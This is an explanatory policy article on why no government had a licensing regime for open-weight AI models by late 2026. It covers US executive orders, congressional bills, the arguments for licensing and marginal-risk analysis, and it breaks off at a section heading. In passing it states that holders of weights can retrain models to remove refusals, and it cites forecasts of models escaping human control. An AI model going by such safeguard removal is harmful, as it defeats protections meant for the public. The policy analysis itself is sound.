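# Why no government had enacted a licensing regime for open-weight AI models by the end of 2026

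## What a government licence to publish model weights would be

A licensing regime for open-weight AI models is a law that bars developers from publishing a model's trained parameters without prior permission from a public authority. Between 2023 and 2026, legislators, researchers and some AI companies proposed such rules for the most capable models. As of 6 December 2026, no government appears to have one in force. Several places have weaker rules, and in the United States at least one developer has held back a model until officials approved it, although no statute required this. People who argue about whether licensing has arrived often disagree about what counts as a licence.

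### Weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them, using a huge body of text and other data, until the model produces useful output. Training is expensive, but anyone can copy the resulting files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They fit on a consumer hard drive, though running a model of that size takes specialised hardware.

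Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, only through a service its developer controls. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers back, but never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some are small enough to run on a personal device. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many don't, and the model is open-weight either way.

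The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault or take the model offline. Developers lose that control once they publish the weights, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies, and anyone who holds a copy can retrain it, even to strip out the refusals that the developer built in. The argument is therefore about permission before release, because a regulator who acts a week late on a closed model can still prevent most future misuse, but one who acts a week after an open release cannot recall the copies.

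Suppose an American company has finished training a large model and plans to upload the weights tomorrow to Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for download. This situation is ordinary. For example, Reflection AI, a New York start-up, unveiled its first open model in October 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

A government licence to publish model weights would be the state's permission for a developer to release them. It differs from the copyright licence that a developer attaches to the files, which sets out what users may do with the model. The MIT licence, a short text borrowed from ordinary software, allows almost anything, and the Chinese developer Z.ai used it for its model GLM-5.2. Meta wrote its own terms for its Llama models, with limits on very large commercial users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 permits downloading,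 self-hosting and further training, but large consumer products must credit the model, and high-revenue firms that resell access to it need a separate agreement. A developer with a government licence would still have to choose a copyright licence.

### Four tests

A rule is a licensing regime for open-weight models only if it passes all of these:

1. It is binding law, so that a developer who ignores it faces a penalty.
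2. It requires permission before release: an official must say yes, and may say no.
3. It reaches the publication of weights, and not only hosted services or exports.
4. It is in force.

Each test excludes something that people have called licensing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, fails the test that a licence must be binding. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also treats the order as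 less than formal licensing. If Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* is right, the president had little choice, because the courts would have quickly struck down a mandatory permit without an existing statute or a new one from Congress to support it.

The White House followed in September with a second order and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is nonbinding too, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

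A licence requires permission, so a duty to notify the government and wait does not count as one. Once the waiting period ends, the developer may publish the weights without anyone's approval. Such a rule is close to a licence, though, and a regulator that routinely objected could make it work much like one.

Publication matters as a separate test because much AI regulation applies to services. China's filing rules, for example, cover chatbots offered to its public, but a developer can post weights without running a chatbot.

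The MONITOR Act comes closest to meeting the requirement that a licensing regime be in force. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to the date on his press release at Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime that would require approval before an advanced model's release. It is still a bill, and even if Congress had passed it with a start date in 2028, it would not meet the requirement until then.

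The tests leave open which models a regime should cover. Most proposals aim at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, but they define the threshold differently. The European Union uses training compute, and its law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14409 leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, who applies a classified test of a model's hacking ability. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a private draft statute, would put safety-reporting duties on developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months. A very large model that is mediocre at hacking could fall under the European rule but not the American one.

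### The same upload under different rules

Under a licensing regime, the company must apply, hand over test results or the model itself, and wait for permission before uploading the weights. The authority can hold up the release just by not answering. In the United States this raises a constitutional problem, since requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint if the thing published is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that a licensing regime should carry free-speech protections regardless. American courts have usually asked for a short deadline and quick judicial review in such cases, so a well-drafted licence might delay the company by weeks rather than years.

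Registration requires far less than a licence. A company submits a form with the model's name, size and a contact address, and can upload the weights the next day. An official can return an incomplete form but cannot reject a complete one on the ground that the model is dangerous.

A transparency duty is an obligation to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, without waiting for approval. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, consisted mainly of such duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Most of the European duties on general-purpose models are also of this kind. Preparing the documents may take a company weeks, but once they are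 in order it chooses its own release date. A regulator can punish missing or false documents, but it cannot block a release because an accurate document describes an alarming model.

With liability alone, the company can upload the weights without filing anything, and people harmed by the model may sue. Before the upload, only the company's own lawyers and insurers are likely to stop it. Ball prefers this route to licensure because he thinks the common law of negligence adapts better to a fast-changing technology. His draft would have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the setting where the harm occurred. It creates no presumption either way. But a developer will rarely have material control over a copy on a stranger's computer, so the threat of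 a lawsuit may deter open-weight releases least, even though nobody can recall them.

A stop order lets the government halt or withdraw a particular model, but developers don't need permission before releasing one. Members of the House proposed this power in July 2026, in a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators drafted another version, along with a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). To prevent a release, an official must learn of the planned upload, judge the model and sign an order in time. If the official doesn't act, the company can publish the weights, whereas under a licensing regime it would still need approval. That difference is tolerable for a closed model, because a late order can still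 shut down the service. For open weights, a late order reaches the company and Hugging Face, but not the people who have already downloaded the files.

An export licence is permission to send a controlled item abroad or give it to foreigners. Whether a company needs one to publish model weights depends on whether the law treats posting them as an export. A public upload reaches every country at once, so a law that does this lets the licensing office (in America, the Commerce Department) veto publication, which makes it very close to a licensing regime. If the law exempts published material, the company does not need a licence. A Chinese draft rule of 2026 also raises the question of whether posting weights counts as an export.

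The remaining kind is de facto licensing, in which developers wait for government assent before release although no law requires it. In June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI complied, and received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, interprets these events as a threat to every other developer. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, reaches the same conclusion and complains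 that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to win approval.

They have a point about the pressure. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it from the public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). But both critics use only closed models as examples, and the practice would look different for our company. It has no legal duty to contact the government, but if it is prudent, it does so anyway, offers early access and waits. Officials can ask it to delay the release and can hint at using other powers. If it uploads the weights anyway, officials may punish the company but cannot retrieve them.

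### How to explain a law that does not exist

Most bills fail in most legislatures, but licensing's failure to pass anywhere is worth explaining because it had prominent backers from 2023 onwards.

There are several possible explanations for the absence of a licensing regime. Evidence of marginal risk may have been too weak. Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow. Companies and researchers organised against restrictions. American politicians feared losing ground to Chinese open models, and they allege that some of these models owe their quality to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Presidents acted through executive orders, which a successor can revoke, and Congress did not replace them with a statute. Perhaps there was also no focusing event in time, meaning a sudden,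 visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda and favours solutions already drafted.

All of these are plausible, which is the trouble with them. Three checks help to sort them.

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, and it soon had 77 signatories. The letter may well affect the bills of late 2026, but neither it nor Kimi K3 can explain why the proposals of 2023 failed, because both came later. Anyone who blames lobbying or Chinese competition for those failures needs evidence of lobbying or fear of China from before they happened.

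Countries can lack the same law for different reasons. President Trump's dislike of regulation may explain why the United States has no licensing regime, but it does not explain why the European Union, which did pass binding duties for general-purpose models, still requires no permission before release. If the explanation for the United States is specific to that country, the EU and China need separate ones.

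The hardest check is to ask whether licensing would plausibly have passed without the supposed cause. The best evidence is usually a draft that changed after someone pushed. Just Security relays press reports that the government's early access under Executive Order 14409 was to last 90 days, and that cutting it to 30 was critical to winning over a sceptical industry. On that account, industry pressure changed the text, but the order would not necessarily have been a licence without it, since the president had no statute to build one on. The check can also miss real causes. If two obstacles were each enough to block a bill, removing only one changes nothing, so one has to imagine both gone.

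### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- September 2023: US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework that includes licensing for developers of advanced models.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- December 2023: A Stanford-led policy brief proposes judging open models by their marginal risk.
- July 2024: A US Commerce Department agency recommends monitoring the evidence over immediate restriction, as ComplexDiscovery recounts.
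- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order, by the Congressional Research Service's dating.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for providers of general-purpose models take effect.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary access and no licence.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
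- 8 July 2026: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release, as the Center for American Progress notes.
- 23 July 2026: House members propose the original FRONTIER Act.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- 29 September 2026: The White House announces a further executive order and a nonbinding accord with AI companies.
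- 3 December 2026: Senator Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act.

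## The case for licensing and the proposals built on it

The demand for AI licences reached the US Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for one, and he agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke it. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records the exchange.

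Altman wanted the licence to apply only above a threshold. He said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest threshold to set, but he preferred one based on capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He wanted to leave start-ups, researchers and open-source developers alone below the threshold, but an open-weight model above it would have needed a licence like any other. Two years later he returned to the Senate and warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

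Two papers from 2023 supplied most of the reasoning for licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued for government oversight of the most capable models and discussed licensing as the preventive option among several ways to enforce safety standards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) focused on open release. It concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and listed licensing, liability and fines among the ways a government might enforce limits on their release.

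Neither group wanted licensing to begin immediately. Anderljung and colleagues reserved it for cases where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might place a burden on developers disproportionate to the risk. Public opinion did not appear to be an obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported government pre-approval of certain AI systems, and a later poll that put support at 70 percent.

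### The argument

Neither paper sets out the case as a chain of premises, but a case for licensing open weights needs these six:

1. Some AI models will enable people to cause mass harm.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.
4. Remedies that act after release, such as lawsuits, fines and stop orders, come too late.
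5. A regulator can recognise a dangerous model before its release.
6. Requiring permission lowers the total harm, once we count the harm that the requirement itself causes.

The case for licensing depends on five claims. Some open-weight models are dangerous, users can remove their safeguards, and copies stay in circulation after release. An official could also identify the danger beforehand, and requiring a permit would help. If all five are true, a government should require permission before a developer publishes such a model's weights. Few people dispute the claims about safeguards and copies. The serious disagreements are about whether the danger is real, whether an official could identify it, and whether a permit would help.

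### Mass harm

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mount cyberattacks of unprecedented power or escape human control. They did not think the models of 2023 could do this. They were forecasting from how earlier models had developed. Some specific abilities had appeared suddenly as developers trained larger models, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. Scores on standard tests had also risen faster than forecasters expected.

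*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that forecasts like this have failed before. In 2010 a biotechnology executive announced the first life form made with a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making pathogens at home, but most of the amateurs were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues saw the same alarm in 2023, after an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about causing a pandemic. The organisers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' advice with Wikipedia and found much the same pointers there. If the information is already public, licensing models does not reduce the danger, and the state might do better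 to control laboratories and the suppliers of materials. They call this problem regulatory mismatch, meaning that a rule is poorly suited to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

The comparison with Wikipedia is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023, but it can't show what later models would be able to do, which was what concerned the supporters of licensing. The two kinds of control are also compatible, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences as well. Still, a forecast that no present evidence can refute is a weak basis for a law that restricts developers now. To support their premise, supporters needed to measure how much danger a release adds, and the methods for doing so were immature in 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues admitted.

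### After the upload

Seger and colleagues found no reliable way to stop people who hold a model's weights from getting around its safeguards. Safeguards on closed models also fail, which is the best objection to this argument for licensing, but a closed model's developer can repair them.

Repairs don't work well for open weights, because nobody has to install the corrected version a developer publishes, and a user who wants to exploit the flaw has reason to keep the old one. Opponents of licensing can accept this and still object that it matters less than it seems, because capabilities spread anyway. Anderljung and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals commonly reproduced newly announced closed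 models within one or two years. A model that a regulator keeps off Hugging Face might therefore still reach the public through theft or imitation.

Supporters can accept this and still want the delay. Security researchers often keep a newly found software flaw secret until the company affected has released a patch, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend similar restraint with dangerous models. Seger and colleagues likewise expected some models to become safe to publish later, as society grew more resilient. Such a licence delays publication, so it is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare. The LLaMA leak also shows that a rule about publication isn't enough. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a second licence, for developing frontier models, that could require protection against theft. They compared it with the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs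 before its test flights.

Whether later remedies come too late depends on the harm. Most law works even though it punishes people afterwards, because the prospect of punishment affects what they do. A company that expects ruinous lawsuits may withhold its weights even if no official requires it to. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended another alternative, in which developers report harmful incidents and outside auditors check their claims under government supervision. Regulators would learn about the risks without needing a much larger staff.

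Liability and incident reporting are little use against a catastrophe. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and once the likely damages exceed everything a company owns, increasing them doesn't deter it further. Incident reports can help regulators deal with later models, but they don't make it possible to recall one already released. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, asked for an agency with the authority to "call things back". An agency could do that to a hosted chatbot but not to published weights. Ordinary law may be enough for fraud or spam, so this part of the argument justifies licensing only a small class of models, and it depends heavily on the regulator's ability to identify them.

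### Picking out the dangerous model

A regulator could use training compute to decide which models need a license, since officials can count it before anyone has tested the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in a footnote, perhaps more than any developer had used by mid-2023. The same figure later appeared in two Senate bills. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Guha and colleagues doubted that compute would remain a reliable indicator of danger, because smaller models kept matching the performance of larger ones.

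Testing for capability is more accurate in principle, but it is harder to do. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash. A general-purpose model isn't built for one particular task, so Guha and colleagues ask what standard a regulator could hold it to. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the American drug approval system would suit frontier models and found a poor fit in several places. The regulated product is hard to define, and the risks are too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities.

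The supporters' own case for regulation supports this objection. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that exhaustive testing is close to impossible, and that users keep finding new abilities and faults long after release. These are reasons to worry about models, but they also mean that a model could pass every test an official sets and turn out to be dangerous a year later, when someone gives it better tools or trains it further.

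The best reply is that the test can be narrower. An official would only have to look for a handful of catastrophic abilities, not certify that a model is safe for every use, and the developer could carry the burden of proof. Marcus proposed something like this to the Senate: a developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument. Seger and colleagues add that an assessment must consider both how the model behaves on release and how others might retrain it for misuse. Such a review would still miss some dangers, and supporters have to accept that it would also hold up some harmless models.

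Open weights remove one of the difficulties. Developers update hosted models frequently, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a change should require a new application. A published file doesn't change, so a developer that improves the model has to upload a new one, and a law could require a new application for each upload. But anyone can modify the file and post their own version, and the regulator would have to decide whether each of those versions needs a licence too.

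A licensing regime would also need someone to review the models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so the American government already licenses AI in a sense. But these devices have narrow purposes, and the agency has been slow to review drugs. Its median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers cited by Guha and colleagues suspect that the agency saved some of that time by relying on weaker evidence. After a ten-month review, a frontier model might no longer be among the most advanced when it was released.

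### Evasion and competition

In June 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in AI as Normal Technology, disputing the claim that requiring permission lowers total harm. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so the state would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training. That might be feasible while training is expensive, but the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that a model like Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. As costs fell, the state would have to monitor more and more people, so licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

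They also expected licensing itself to cause harm. Only a handful of companies would be able to develop the best models, and thousands of applications would depend on those models, so one security flaw could expose all of those applications at once. The same companies would gain more power over what people can say and read through AI, and more influence over their own regulation.

These objections conflict, because a law that nobody can enforce will not drive small developers out of the market. Both can be right only if honest developers obey the law and dangerous ones don't. That is quite possible, and it would be the worst result, since the public would lose the benefits of open models and still face the danger.

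Enforcement is less of a problem for a licence to publish, though, than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They were writing about licences to build models, which are harder to enforce because a developer can hide a training run. A regulator needs no surveillance to discover that a company has uploaded weights to Hugging Face under its own name. Anonymous leaks would remain a problem, and foreign developers would be a more serious one, because the United States has little power to enforce a licence against a company in Beijing.

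The objection that licensing would concentrate the industry is stronger. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where heavy approval requirements coincide with high barriers to entry and limited competition. Anderljung and colleagues grant that regulation can entrench established companies. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and a waiting period before former officials can work for companies they regulated. These measures would probably not be enough when the established companies are among the richest in the world. A rule that covered only the publication of weights would also distort competition, because closed developers could keep selling access to their models while open developers waited for permits.

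Nobody in 2023 could say how much harm a delay would prevent or how much research and competition would be lost, so the last premise was largely a guess. Seger and colleagues tried to strengthen it by arguing that developers could keep many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors controlled access. Doubts about enforcement have outlasted the models that prompted them. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can regulate the use of AI at home but that structural constraints weaken the usual methods when applied to development at the global frontier.

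### Three proposals in Congress

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. In September 2023 they published a short framework for legislation, which is available in the AI policy database AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes in detail.

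| Proposal | Who would have needed permission | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | No number; GPT-4 is the example | No mention | Published as a framework, without bill text |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 (December 2024) | Nobody automatically; developers had to test and notify, and the Commerce Department could forbid deployment | More than 10^26 training operations, for general-purpose models and those designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Open release counts as deployment | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 19 December 2024 |
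| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Developers of covered models, who could deploy only while complying with an Energy Department testing programme | More than 10^26 training operations | Open release counts as deployment | Introduced; not enacted by December 2026 |

Only the framework required a licence outright. To get one, a company would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The licence seems to attach to the company, and the text leaves open whether a licensed company would need new permission for each model, let alone for each upload. The framework doesn't mention open weights, which is odd because Hawley and Blumenthal had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak only three months earlier. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to the legal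 blog Inside Privacy.

Another licensing plan from that summer would have been even less well targeted. In July 2023 Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a licence for dominant technology platforms, defined by their users and sales. As Guha and colleagues observe, OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company doesn't have to be dominant to release a transformative model.

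S. 5616 was a complete bill that would have let the government block the deployment of covered AI models. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation. Before deploying a covered model, a developer would run the evaluation, submit the results and give notice. The office could then open a review, with 90 days to finish, and forbid deployment if it found chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model would face up to ten years in prison. But the office did not have to review any model, and without a review, a developer needed no approval. The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait during a review, though the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

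The bill partly addressed the objection about Wikipedia. The office would have had to establish a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model, and the evaluation would have tested for risk above it. This differs from marginal risk because the baseline excludes closed frontier models. An open model with a dangerous ability would therefore have counted as raising the risk even if an equally capable closed model already offered that ability.

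Its definitions were also broad. A developer was anyone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one (trained it further on new data), and the rules applied to any model above the threshold that was available to users in the United States. Read literally, they would have required a student who adapted and posted a very large open model, or a foreign company whose weights Americans could download, to run the federal evaluation and notify the government before release. The fine for failing to comply could reach $1 million a day.

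S. 5616 went to committee about two weeks before that Congress ended and lapsed with it. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time. A bill introduced so late has almost no chance of passing, whatever its merits, so its failure is weak evidence that opposition defeated it.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act was stricter about participation in testing. Developers would have had to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. Those that released a covered model without complying, whether or not its weights were open, would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day, the amount S. 5616 had set as a maximum. But Biometric Update's article describes only cooperation with the testing as a condition for release. It mentions no minimum score and no power to block a model that did badly, so a developer that cooperated could apparently have released a model with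 alarming results. Within 360 days, the department would have had to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that included licensing requirements and options as far-reaching as nationalisation. The testing programme would have expired after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

From 2023 to 2025, the proposals addressed open weights more clearly, but their requirements for permission became weaker. None of them reached Congress as a bill requiring a licence to publish weights, so Congress did not reject such a licence in these years, at least not in these proposals.

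Any version that did require permission would face the constitutional objection to prior restraints on speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation. Supporters of licensing can argue that weights are more like machinery than text, since people run them rather than read them. Opponents can answer that people run software too, and that programmers publish it to share ideas. Vagle's advice to build in speech protections either way looks sensible, and S. 5616 included some. If the office had forbidden a model, its developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days to decide. The bill did not provide for quick review by a judge. Courts have not settled whether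 the First Amendment protects model weights. That uncertainty may have made legislators cautious, but no court has yet struck down a licence because of it.

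## How much danger open weights add

Guha and colleagues found that the chatbots' advice on pandemics largely repeated Wikipedia. The same comparison with existing sources is possible for any kind of misuse. Anyone who wants to stop a model from being published has to say what they are comparing it with, and that choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the model adds danger.

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues) treated marginal risk as the central question for policy, meaning the risk open models add compared with either closed models or older technologies such as search engines. The brief, published in December 2023 while senators were still discussing licences, concluded that evidence of marginal risk was "quite limited".

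### Six steps

Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They borrowed from threat modelling, the method computer-security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through these steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
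2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models raise the risk above that level, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

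Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two threats and got opposite results. The first was automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had programs for this, some of them free, and defenders used the same programs to find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open model, while Google was already using language models to improve its own testing. They judged the marginal risk low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

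"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" describes the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which already had identifiable victims. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. Open image models added to the problem because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, then pass the result to people with no technical skill. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but open models ran on a user's own laptop or even phone.

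Kapoor and colleagues included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, but the result for images is evidence against their having designed a test that open models always pass. They checked seven studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't show on its own that open models make society less safe.

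### The same model against four baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 untrained people attempt a certain attack each year, and a company wants to publish a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. If all 1,000 used the new model, 40 would succeed. How much danger the release adds depends on what the attackers would have used otherwise.

| What the attackers would use otherwise | Successes a year | Added by the new model |
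|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 12 | 28 |
| A closed model with safeguards that mostly hold | 16 | 24 |
| An open-weight model published last year | 32 | 8 |
| A closed model with safeguards that are easy to get round | 36 | 4 |

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the number of times attackers succeed with it minus the number of times they succeed with a baseline tool. Two people who agree on every fact about the model may therefore disagree about its risk because they use different baselines. One may call the release dangerous because it adds 28 successes, while the other calls it harmless because it adds 4.

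Attackers will presumably use the best tool they can get, so the baseline is the highest figure among the tools available to them. If a closed model with weak safeguards is on the market, the new open release adds 4. If the closed model's developer then fixes the safeguards, the next-best tool is last year's open model, and the same release adds 8. Better safeguards on closed models can therefore make an open release look more dangerous.

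Defences can also reduce the danger that open weights add. Suppose companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, and this stops three in four attempts, whatever tool the attacker used. Successes with the new model fall from 40 to 10, and successes with a search engine fall from 12 to 3, so the difference shrinks from 28 to 7. A government might prefer to pay for screening rather than license models, since screening also works against people who don't use a model.

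The example also shows a weakness in the test when a regulator applies it to successive releases. If the regulator permits any model that adds fewer than ten successes a year to the current baseline, five successive models that each add eight will all pass, and 40 more people will succeed each year. The fixed baseline in S. 5616 avoids this problem, but a regulator using it can blame a new model for danger that blocking the model would not remove.

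The two versions suit different decisions. An official deciding whether to allow one model's release needs to know how much danger that release would add. A legislator deciding whether to have a licensing regime should compare a world in which every dangerous model needs permission with one in which none does, because the danger added each year accumulates.

### The evidence of 2023 and early 2024

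For most of the threats that Bommasani and colleagues examined, the hard part was something a language model did not supply. People who spread disinformation need an audience more than text. A fraudulent email is dangerous mainly because of the malicious software attached to it, which browsers and operating systems try to block. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, equipment and practical experience. Bommasani and colleagues thought governments would often do better to act at these later points.

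They were less sure about scams that clone a relative's voice. These scams had real victims, but so did traditional ones, and nobody had shown that cloned voices worked better. Closed services offered some deterrence, since a provider can demand a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it.

Two studies published in early 2024 supported the sceptics on biology. In Kapoor and colleagues' summary, using a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. These studies are better evidence than the exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which lacked that comparison.

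This evidence is also limited, because the studies covered the models of their day and information is only part of what a model can provide. A novice might find every necessary fact on Wikipedia and still fail because the experiment went wrong and nobody was there to explain why. A model that could explain it would add danger without revealing anything secret. To measure this for a current open model, researchers would need to give a harmless laboratory task to three groups of novices: one with only a search engine, one with a closed model whose safeguards are on, and one with the open model with its refusals removed. They would have to record what the novices managed to do, since a quiz would only measure what they had learned.

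The images pose a problem for supporters of licensing because the evidence of added danger was best for this harm, yet a licence for compute-intensive models would not have covered the models that produced them. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that these image models took vastly less computation to train than the models that licensing proposals targeted. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also have brought in a great many small developers. Supporters were still relying on forecasts of harm from the largest language models, to which a licence could have applied.

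### The test enters American policy

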